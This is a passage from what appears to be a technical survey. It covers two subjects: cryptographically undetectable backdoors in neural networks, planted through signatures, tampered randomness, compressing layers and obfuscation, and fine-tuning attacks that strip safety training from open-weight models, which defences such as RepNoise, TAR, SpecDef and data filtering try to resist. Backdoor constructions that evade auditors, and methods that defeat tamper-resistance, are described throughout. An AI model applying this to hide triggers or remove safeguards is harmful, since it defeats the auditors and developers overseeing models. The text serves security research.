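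|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible for every efficient auditor A. The auditor lacks only the key, as Kerckhoffs's rule requires. White-box and black-box undetectability are the versions for auditors with white-box and black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for an auditor who sees only averages, such as the error rate on D.

Undetectability implies most of the stealth condition. If Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise an auditor could detect the difference by measuring accuracy. For the same reason, inputs that activate the backdoor must almost never appear in ordinary data.

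The definition means little unless the parties have fixed Train. If a client lets a contractor choose the architecture and training method, there is no distribution of honest models to compare against. Developers of the largest language models might run the full training process only once, so an auditor couldn't sample honest models even if the method were public. Being unable to sample honest models makes a proof of detectability harder to use, but it doesn't weaken a proof of undetectability, which holds even for auditors who can run Train as often as they like.

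A separate property, non-replicability, concerns outsiders who have seen the backdoor in use. Its definition compares two attackers, neither of whom has the key. Both receive h̃, but only the first can submit inputs to Activate and see the altered versions. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the model labels differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with access to Activate, some efficient attacker without it does almost as well.

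The comparison is necessary because many honest classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs that the model misclassifies after a small change. If outsiders can find these 30% of the time without any help, a definition that required them to fail would be impossible to satisfy. The first attacker also may not submit an altered input that it received from Activate. Otherwise it could pair that input with a slightly different original and claim to have found a new adversarial example.

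### A backdoor built from signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier, starting with a simple version that uses a checksum. Suppose the input has 100,000 coordinates. The attacker divides them into 128 groups and picks a random secret bit for each group. The backdoor activates if the parity (odd or even) of the number of non-negative coordinates in every group matches that group's secret bit. One further coordinate determines which label the model gives.

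A given input satisfies all 128 conditions with probability 2^-128. The key holder can make any input satisfy them by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate in each group. An auditor who makes q queries activates the backdoor with probability at most q/2^128, or about 2^-88 for a trillion queries. This bound holds however much computing power the auditor has, so black-box undetectability alone requires no unproved assumption. But anyone who can read the weights can read the secret bits and use the backdoor.

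Digital signatures solve this second problem. The attacker treats each input as having three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a space σ long enough for a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key, and the model contains only the public key. To activate the backdoor, the key holder sets y to get the desired label and writes a signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits. Even compact signatures take a few hundred bits, which would fit in the least significant bits of a photograph but not in the last digits of the numbers in a loan application.

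An auditor with the weights can see the signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable. However, the auditor still can't find an input on which h and h̃ differ without forging a signature. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build secure signature schemes.

The proof of non-replicability considers an outsider who has seen many triggers and produces a new pair of inputs. If the new altered input contains a valid signature, the outsider has forged one. The 2022 paper needs the stricter version of the forgery game for this case, because otherwise an outsider might turn one trigger into another by altering only the signature. If the altered input doesn't contain a valid signature, the pair is unrelated to the backdoor, and the outsider could have found it without seeing any triggers, by generating their own key pair, putting their own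 public key into the model, and making practice triggers themselves.

The signature check doesn't have to make the network much larger. With some lattice-based signature schemes, the check fits into four layers, so it doesn't deepen a network that already has at least four. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a network might look fairly natural, but they don't prove that it would fool an auditor who reads the weights.

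### Surviving further training

A client might fine-tune a model after delivery and hope that this disrupts any backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight alone would affect the model's error. Goldwasser and colleagues use this to build networks that gradient descent can't change. They combine three copies of a network and add a final unit that outputs the majority answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority answer stays the same and every gradient is zero.

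The new network is about three times as large as the original and only one layer deeper. The theorem doesn't cover methods that change many weights at once without using gradients, since these could alter two copies together. A client would also probably become suspicious of a model that learned nothing from fine-tuning.

The signature backdoor can persist less conspicuously. Ordinary inputs never contain a valid signature, so the part of the network that checks for one always outputs "no" on them. If that part ends in a unit that outputs zero for every negative input, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so its gradients are zero, while the rest of the model can train normally.

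### Tampering only with the randomness

The strongest construction in the 2022 paper is undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the vectors gᵢ and x coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The honest method draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

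The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding s to an input then rotates the angle inside every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half-turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if a feature's angle is 36° (cosine 0.81) and ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, adding s moves the angle to 216° (cosine −0.81). Because every term changes sign, the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite label. This works for any weights wᵢ, provided the original sum isn't too close to zero.

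The honest vectors spread out smoothly in every direction, while the attacker's lie close to a stack of parallel planes perpendicular to s. Cryptographers call this pattern "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who looks along s can see it, but the auditor doesn't know s. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that detecting a closely related pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of all points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Finding the shortest step between lattice points is easy in two dimensions, but no known efficient algorithm comes close to finding it in hundreds of dimensions.

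More exactly, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient quantum algorithm solves both of the following problems on arbitrary n-dimensional lattices. One is to decide whether the shortest non-zero vector is shorter than some length or longer than a polynomial multiple of that length. The other is to find n linearly independent vectors that are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. The rest of the proof is a short reduction showing that anyone who could tell the finished classifiers apart could also tell the two kinds of gᵢ apart, by training a classifier on them and examining it.

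The contractor trains the model honestly except when choosing the random numbers. The client can specify the data and code, demand a proof that the contractor followed each step, and inspect the random numbers afterwards, but none of these checks reveals the backdoor if the contractor chose those numbers. They would also fail to reveal it if the training method came with a guarantee against adversarial examples, so the construction limits what an auditor can certify about robustness.

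The construction has two weaknesses. The trigger always changes an input x to x + s, so anyone who sees both versions can subtract them to recover the key s. The network also has a single hidden layer that stays at its random starting values, whereas developers train nearly all the layers of most modern networks. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

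The theorem is also asymptotic. To keep the alteration small, the attacker can use a secret vector with only d^(1/c) non-zero coordinates out of d, for a constant c. With d = 10,000 and c = 4, the trigger changes ten coordinates, but the proof then relies on a lattice problem in about ten dimensions, which is easy. Finding the right ten coordinates may still be hard for an auditor, but the lattice assumption no longer guarantees that it is.

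A second version uses ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The attacker draws the random weights so that they vary slightly more than usual along one secret direction with few non-zero coordinates. Detecting that direction is the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. Under that conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has made a moderately large group all friends with each other in a network where each pair of people is otherwise friends with probability one half.

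### Statistical undetectability

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box results to networks with many layers. Its backdoor lets the key holder make a large change to the input that barely affects the model's output, rather than a small change that flips it. This could let a forbidden image pass as an approved one, but it doesn't let the key holder choose any output they like.

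The networks must satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random normal numbers, which compresses n input values into m.
2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

Without the third constraint, inputs could be any real numbers, and anyone could use school algebra to find a change to the input that leaves the compressing layer's output unchanged. The second constraint ensures that any two inputs with nearly equal outputs were also nearly equal after the first layer, where the cryptographic argument applies. It also excludes networks whose later layers compress, which include most ordinary classifiers because they reduce an image to a handful of categories. Standard language models are outside the class too, because they learn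 their first layer.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a random vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1. They then draw each row of the matrix from the normal distribution, on the condition that its dot product with z is almost zero. For instance, if z = (1, −1, 1, 1), a suitable row is (0.80, 1.10, −0.50, 0.81), because 0.80 − 1.10 − 0.50 + 0.81 = 0.01. For a four-entry row drawn without this condition, the product is typically around 2 or −2. Adding z to any input then leaves the output of the first layer almost unchanged.

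Honest matrices have such vectors too, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. The attacker avoids the search by choosing the vector first. This makes matrices with more of these vectors come up slightly too often, which is the only statistical trace. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of such vectors varies little between matrices when n is much larger than m. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is therefore at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This distance limits any auditor's advantage in telling them apart, even with unlimited computing time.

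If n/m = 10,000, √(m/n) is 1%, which is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense. Reducing it to 2^-40 would require n/m to be 2^80, which is impossible for a real network. A computationally undetectable backdoor limits efficient auditors to a negligible advantage but guarantees nothing against computationally unlimited ones, while this backdoor limits both to a small advantage. Neither property implies the other, even though "statistical" usually refers to the stronger one.

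The auditor can achieve an advantage of this order with a simple test on the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Forcing a row's product with z to be near zero reduces the row's expected sum of squares by about one. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, the squared entries of an honest matrix sum to 100,000,000 on average, and those of a backdoored matrix to about 99,999,900. Random variation has a standard deviation of about 14,000, so the test is right about 50.14% of the time. An auditor would need around 200,000 models, either all honest or all backdoored, to be reasonably confident, so a 1% advantage is of little use to an auditor with one model.

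### What the key is worth

A backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure its strength as

(smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference the key holder gets).

If the ratio is 1,000, the key holder can always make two inputs look at least a thousand times more alike to the model than any outsider could. If it is below 1, the key gives no guaranteed advantage over an outsider.

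The lattice-based backdoor from 2022 fails by this measure. Its strength is less than 1, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues, so an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their alterations were much smaller than those needed for naturally occurring adversarial examples, but they didn't analyse what an outsider could do with the finished model. Their theorem that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but it no longer supports the story in which applicants pay the contractor for access, since they could fool this classifier on their own.

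The new construction has a strength of at least roughly 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor that grows with the number of layers and with how unevenly they stretch distances. At n/m = 10,000 this is enormous. But the same paper's demonstration uses a network trained on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256, and at that scale the bound is too weak to be useful. Here 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is 448, so the bound is well below 1 even before dividing by the remaining factor. √(m/n) is 0.57, which doesn't rule out easy detection either. The network did reach about 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for purely linear models, which shows that a network under these constraints can learn something useful.

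Separate experiments suggest that the backdoor may be stronger in practice than the theorem guarantees. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs in a single layer, the secret vector produced results hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best that three algorithms found. But the planted backdoor was much stronger than the statistical guarantee allows, so an auditor with unlimited time could try all 2^100 vectors and notice one that an honest matrix would almost never have. A standard test found nothing unusual in the rows, and Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would, though they haven't proved it.

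An honest developer could use the same construction to prove that they trained a model. Only the trainer can produce z, and anyone can check it by querying the model twice. Revealing z gives the secret away, but the developer could repeat the demonstration by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without disclosing it.

### Obfuscated models

Another way to hide a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights is to scramble the whole model with an indistinguishability obfuscator. Given two programs that reach the same result by different steps, as (a + b)² and a² + 2ab + b² do, the obfuscator rewrites either one so that no efficient observer can tell which it started from. This guarantee applies only if the two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input.

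A backdoored model and a clean one give different outputs on triggers, so obfuscation doesn't automatically hide the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues abandoned the simplest version of this idea because the guarantee is too weak. Cryptographers have a standard two-step argument for such cases, which starts with a pseudorandom generator G that stretches 128 bits to 256.

1. Add a check to the clean model that activates if part of the input, s, satisfies G(s) = r, where r is a random 256-bit string. G can produce only a tiny fraction of such strings, so almost certainly no s works. The model behaves exactly as before, and obfuscation hides the useless check.
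2. Replace r with G(s₀) for a secret s₀. No efficient observer can tell this string from a random one, so the model looks the same. But now s₀ activates the check.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, give a general method for planting white-box undetectable backdoors in obfuscated networks. They argue that a company might legitimately obfuscate its models to protect trade secrets. They also extend the definition and the attack to language models. Text has no least significant digits in which to hide a trigger, so they use steganographic functions, which conceal a message inside something that looks ordinary.

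The main limitation is practical. Bogdanov and colleagues describe indistinguishability obfuscation as far too inefficient to use at present. They also note that even the honest models in this result must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated model. The obfuscation would immediately expose a contractor whose client expected an ordinary network.

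Bogdanov and colleagues describe two other 2026 papers that target more practical image classifiers. One gives a proof, based on sparse PCA, that its backdoor is computationally undetectable. The other reports experiments in which the backdoor withstood several defences.

### The hardness assumptions after December 2026

Most of these results would fail if someone found an efficient algorithm for the underlying problem.

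| Backdoor | Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Undetectable through queries | None |
| Signature check | Outsiders can't make triggers, even with the weights | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Undetectable from the weights | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU features | Undetectable from the weights | Planted clique is hard on average |
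| Compressing first layer | Advantage of any auditor is at most about √(m/n) | None |
| Compressing first layer | Outsiders can't match the key holder | Lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscated network | Undetectable from the weights | Secure obfuscation exists |

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic tool. The joint statement of December 2026 made that out of date, but it gives no reason to doubt the assumptions in the table. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms, but the NIST post-quantum standards unaffected by the weaknesses include several based on lattices with a special algebraic structure. An efficient algorithm for arbitrary lattices would also work on structured ones, so the weaknesses are very unlikely to involve such an algorithm.

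The discovery could matter more for signed weights. If a developer uses an affected signature scheme, an attacker who learns of the weakness might forge a signature on an edited model. Developers can reduce this risk by switching to a post-quantum scheme. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that some systems already sign software with one, ML-DSA. The same weakness would help an auditor whose suspect model contained a backdoor built on an affected scheme, because the auditor could read the public key from the weights and forge a trigger. But a contractor who wants to plant a new backdoor can choose another scheme.

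Anthropic's separate papers on lattices, from November 2026, are closer to the backdoor proofs. They contain a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which for a fixed number of components means about n^(log n) steps. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers reviewed the results and reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and none in classical attacks on mainstream systems based on either kind of lattice. Other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which the backdoor proofs use.

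This formula is a poor guide to how many operations an attack on any particular standard would take. The smallest post-quantum standards have n = 256, so n^(log n) is 2^64 with logarithms in base 2, which seems almost feasible. CIRG estimates that an attack would actually take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

A more general result came in October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true takes exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note written largely by ChatGPT, uses the refutation to derive an attack on structured lattice problems, but does not claim the attack is practical. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer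 than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The main backdoor theorems assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so a slightly subexponential attack wouldn't contradict them. One variant by Bogdanov and colleagues, in which the first layer compresses the input to a single number, assumes that lattice problems resist even some attacks that take much longer than polynomial time. A slightly subexponential attack would threaten that variant first.

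If lattice problems turned out to be easy, an auditor with the weights could detect the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. The 2026 lattice-based backdoor would remain as hard to detect as before, because its undetectability requires no assumption. But its key might become useless, since outsiders might then find equally good collisions without it, in both honest and backdoored models.

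## Defining fine-tuning attacks on safety training

A fine-tuning attacker may have the model's weights, through an open release or theft, or may only be able to upload data to a provider's fine-tuning service. These kinds of access differ so much that each needs its own adversary model.

### Holding the weights or using a service

Someone who holds the weights can change the model's architecture, its training objective and how it generates answers. They can repeat a failed attack as often as they can afford, and the developer can't intervene. A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the training data and perhaps a few settings, and usually pays by the token. The provider runs the training, and can test the resulting model or refuse to serve it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning therefore help only a provider.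 A developer who publishes weights has to build any defence into them before release.

An attacker who downloads a model and retrains it has no auditor to deceive, so the definition can omit the stealth condition. For a customer of a provider's fine-tuning service, stealth means getting the data past the provider's checks and the trained model past any tests. Checking each uploaded example separately can miss an attack, because customers can craft data that passes moderation and still makes the model harmful. Neither attacker needs to hide a trigger, although a customer could also upload poisoned data that plants one.

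### The four immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out the conditions a defence must meet before a model counts as "immunized". Each condition rules out a defence that would otherwise look successful.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of a defence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Harmful training doesn't push the model past a harm threshold | Ordinary refusal training, which a few harmful examples can undo |
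| Stability | The model does about as well on harmless tasks as before | Replacing the weights with random noise |
| Generalization | Resistance extends to harmful data that the defender never saw | Training the model to resist one known dataset |
| Trainability | Harmless fine-tuning takes about as many steps as before | Making every kind of training fail |

Resistance to harmful fine-tuning can be strong or weak. Let f(t) be the model's measured harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and φ the highest level the defender accepts. Strong resistance requires f(t) ≤ φ for every t. Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. If an attacker can run at most 1,000 steps and the model first exceeds φ after 1,500, the model is weakly but not strongly resistant.

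Generalization also has two versions. If a defender prepares with toxic text, the attacker might use different toxic text or, in a harder test, harmful questions and answers. Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But the 2024 paper warns that honest users would then want to undo the defence too.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) designed a defence, RepNoise, around these conditions. It pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, so that little remains for an attacker to recover. They attacked a Llama 2 chat model with up to 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the defended model's never exceeded 0.13. They claim only that the defence generalizes to harmful data from the same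 distribution.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduce TAR, a tamper-resistant training method that simulates fine-tuning attacks while building the safeguard. TAR repeatedly attacks the current model, measures how safe the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack does less damage. When they maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. Making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible eventually impeded the simulated attack throughout. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

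### Hitting time and attack families

Weak resistance counts training steps but doesn't say whose. An attacker with a badly chosen learning rate may need thousands of steps where a better-prepared one needs thirty. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues made the condition more precise by defining hitting time for a specified attack A. The attack's description includes which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the learning rate and how the attacker samples data. Starting from released weights θ, the hitting time is

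τ(θ; A) = the smallest t at which the expected loss on the attacker's data is at most ε.

If the attack never gets there, the hitting time is infinite.

An attack family is the set of attacks that a claim covers. A certificate is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, that satisfies

B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in the family.

The certificate therefore can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest attack. If three attacks need 5,000, 900 and 40 updates, a valid certificate for that family can guarantee at most 40. Adding attacks to the family can lower this limit but can't raise it.

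Experiments can't establish a lower bound on the hitting time of every possible attack. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the fastest hitting time, and a failed attack doesn't show that untried attacks would also fail. Because the definition uses an expected hitting time, an attacker who runs the same attack with ten random seeds and keeps the best model may succeed sooner than that figure suggests. The definition should therefore limit repeated attempts or count them towards the budget.

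Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* how much depends on a single setting. They trained models on questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology benchmark used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge. The table gives the average number of updates each model needed to reach 60% accuracy.

| Model | Rate 10^-6 | Rate 5 × 10^-6 | Rate 10^-5 | Rate 3 × 10^-5 |
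|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| With RepNoise | Not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| With TAR | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have concluded that both defences work. The defended models also started with lower accuracy than the undefended one, so part of the remaining delay is due to the larger gap between their starting accuracy and the target. RepNoise's original tests used harmful questions and answers rather than this benchmark, so these results don't refute them directly, but they show that its resistance doesn't extend to every harmful task.

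The 2024 paper on immunization recommends sweeping the learning rate from one too low for any learning to one high enough to ruin the model. It also recommends testing attacks designed with the defence in mind. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* includes such adaptive tests, which change the attacker's training settings and loss. It suggests simulating attackers with a wider range of learning rates and optimisers while training the defence.

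### The cheapest other route

An attacker who downloads a well-defended model doesn't have to use it. The cost of obtaining a harmful model of a given ability is

min(cost of breaking this model, cost of the cheapest other route).

Suppose a defence raises the first cost from $200 to $5 million. If training a comparable model costs $2 million, the attacker pays at most $2 million. If someone has published an equally capable unprotected model and adapting it costs $300, the attacker pays $300, which is $100 more than without the defence. Strengthening the defence further would not raise the attacker's cost in either case.

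For the same reason, strong resistance is possible only if the attack family excludes training from scratch. Someone who holds the weights can overwrite them with random numbers and train a new model. If the attack family includes this option, the shortest hitting time is at most the number of updates that training from scratch takes, whatever the developer did.

Researchers on tamper resistance generally state a limit on the attacker's resources. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the original training compute. Rosati, Zeng and their co-authors also exclude attackers with enough resources for distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the old one. These exclusions are reasonable for testing a defence, but a developer who wants to claim that a release adds little risk also has to estimate the resources that the excluded attacks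 would require.

In a small experiment from October 2026, Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to classify news articles and then removed its ability to recognise two of the topics. Relearning them took 252 updates on average, whereas the original pretrained model, which had never received the news training, learned them in 75. An attacker who could download the original would have no reason to attack the modified model, unless they also needed its much higher accuracy on the remaining topics.

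### Why removing information is not enough

Some defences aim to leave the attacker nothing to recover. A developer can filter harmful documents out of the training data, or use unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. Researchers often describe both in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. The October paper uses an example with a single parameter to prove that zero mutual information between a released model and the harmful material doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

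Let the input X be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the harmful task be to output Y = X. The model outputs aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0. Every output is then 0, so nobody can learn anything about Y from it. An attacker now fine-tunes on correct examples with the squared loss

½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²,

where the two sides are equal because Y = X and X² = 1. At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1. The loss is now zero and the model performs the harmful task perfectly. Its hitting time is one update.

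A certificate that depends only on mutual information must give the same guarantee for every model where that information is zero. This model is one of them and can be attacked in one update, so the certificate cannot guarantee that an attack needs more than one. The same limit applies when the developer filters out all harmful data. The developer can leave *a* at its starting value of 0 and train a separate part of the model on safe data alone, so that the weights contain no information about the harmful dataset. The attack still takes one update, because the input is already in a form that makes the task easy to learn.

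The example rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't show that real models relearn quickly after filtering or unlearning. How quickly a model relearns depends on how its weights are arranged as well as what it computes.

A model that multiplies its input by ab gives the same outputs with a = 10 and b = 0.1 as with a = b = 1. Suppose an attacker wants the product ab to be 2 and trains with the loss ½(ab − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.001. One update raises the product from 1 to about 1.002 if the weights start at a = b = 1, but to about 1.1 if they start at a = 10 and b = 0.1. The second increase is roughly fifty times as large because the gradient for b is proportional to a.

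Language models contain groups of weights that affect the output only through their product, so they allow the same kind of rescaling. Rescaling changes the attacker's speed without changing the information in the model, so any certificate based on information alone is limited by the rescaled version that is fastest to attack. Rosati and colleagues rescaled one scrubbed BERT-Tiny model and cut its relearning time from 280 updates to 25. They used the best of three learning rates for each version, but only one seed.

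Some of these differences are only differences in learning rate. In another experiment, the researchers released a model in fourteen versions that all gave the same uninformative outputs. The fastest version usually relearned its task after one update, while several had not relearned it after 500. For every version but one, an attacker could reproduce the fastest version's training run exactly by choosing a different learning rate. The exception had a gradient of zero, an obstacle the attacker could remove by changing the frozen weights. A long hitting time at a fixed learning rate is therefore weak evidence of resistance.

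### The Deep Ignorance models

The best-known evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

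O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, about 0.06% as much text as the original training used. Two of the four runs trained all the weights, and the other two trained a small set of added weights. They reported substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after training had lasted. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it undid both safeguards they compared with filtering.

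In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues attacked the filtered and unfiltered models directly with 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and held back another 100 for testing. Each attack lasted 293 updates. They also attacked a rescaled version of each model.

| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
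| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions (69.3% against 68.9%). It could also make the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. The October paper concludes that the tamper resistance in the 2025 study was an artefact of how the weights were arranged.

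The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers used three seeds and one optimiser, plain stochastic gradient descent, at one learning rate. They measured accuracy only every 25 updates, so 125 and 150 updates are just one measurement apart. They also didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model. Under their own definition, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, and filtering might still delay the attacker in that comparison. On the held-back questions, the quick filtered model remained six points behind the ordinary unfiltered one, although with only 100 questions this gap could be chance.

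The two studies also measured different things. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used scientific text as training data, while the later one used benchmark questions, which can teach a model test-taking tricks as well as biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Before rescaling, the filtered model scored about the same on the held-back questions. Because of such shortcuts, the 2025 study left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

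The learning-rate experiment from February 2026 was a further check using a different optimiser, AdamW. The filtered model did not reach 60% within 510 updates at a learning rate of 10^-5, but reached it in about 126 at 3 × 10^-5. TAR, on a different model, took 66 updates at the higher rate. Filtering probably does slow attackers down, but the figure of 10,000 steps applies to one kind of attack and shouldn't appear in a claim about attackers in general.

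### Guarantees from curvature

The shape of the loss might certify resistance to fine-tuning even if information at release can't. Near a minimum, the loss can rise steeply in some directions and gently in others. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A large κ can slow gradient descent because the steep directions force the attacker to take small steps, which make little progress in the gentle directions.

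*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as immunized if the condition number κ is much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw data, κ is no larger for the legitimate task, and the model still performs the legitimate task well. The analysis covers linear models in which the attacker trains only a final layer. It also shows that immunization is impossible if the harmful and legitimate data vary most in the same directions, in the same order, because no model can then make one task hard to learn and the other easy.

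The definition relies on a standard bound for gradient descent,

(distance to the optimum after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × (starting distance)².

With κ = 1,000, the right-hand side takes about 693 steps to halve. But this only limits how slow the attacker can be, so the attack could take fewer steps. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, November 2026) makes this correction, stating that a large condition number isn't sufficient for slow fine-tuning.

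A loss with two parameters shows why. Let the loss be ½(1000x² + y²), so κ = 1,000, and the attacker's learning rate be 1/1000. An attacker who starts at x = 0 and y = 1 shrinks y by 0.1% per step and needs about 693 steps to halve it. An attacker who starts at x = 1 and y = 0 reaches the minimum in one step. The curvature is the same in both cases, but the gradient norm is 1 at the slow starting point and 1,000 at the fast one.

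Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that the model sit on a plateau where the gradients of the harmful loss are small. They prove a lower bound on the loss that remains after t steps of gradient descent. The bound is strongest when κ is large and the gradients along the attacker's path are small. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, unlike the loss of a language model. Their training method also flattens the loss only near the released weights, so an attacker may reach larger gradients later. Rescaling can also enlarge a gradient without changing the model's outputs. In the earlier example with the product ab, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) made the gradient about seven times as large.

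In a February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues guarantee slow training in another way, then prove how an attacker can defeat it. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies some components of the weights by a large factor and compensates elsewhere to keep the model's outputs the same. The loss then curves so sharply that a normal learning rate makes training collapse, while a rate low enough to avoid collapse is too small to have any effect. With a factor of 10,000, relearning WMDP-Bio failed at all five learning rates tested, usually within about ten updates. For harmful questions and answers, that factor stopped only some of the runs, and a factor of a million stopped all of them.

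The guarantee holds against ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce the factor to its k-th root by training a model about k times as large. Reducing a factor of 10,000 to 10 takes a model about four times as large, and if the developer raises the factor to a million, the attacker needs a model only about six times as large. The theorem covers a broad class of defences that slow convergence, so improving SpecDef's design would not avoid this weakness. The paper therefore separates a "safety regime", which concerns accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. SpecDef also reduces trainability, because it slows training on harmless data.

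### TamperBench

*TamperBench* is the broadest test of how well refusals survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, two of which were fine-tuning on harmless data. For each model and attack, they ran an automated search over 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model.

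StrongREJECT, an automated grader, scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on that test.

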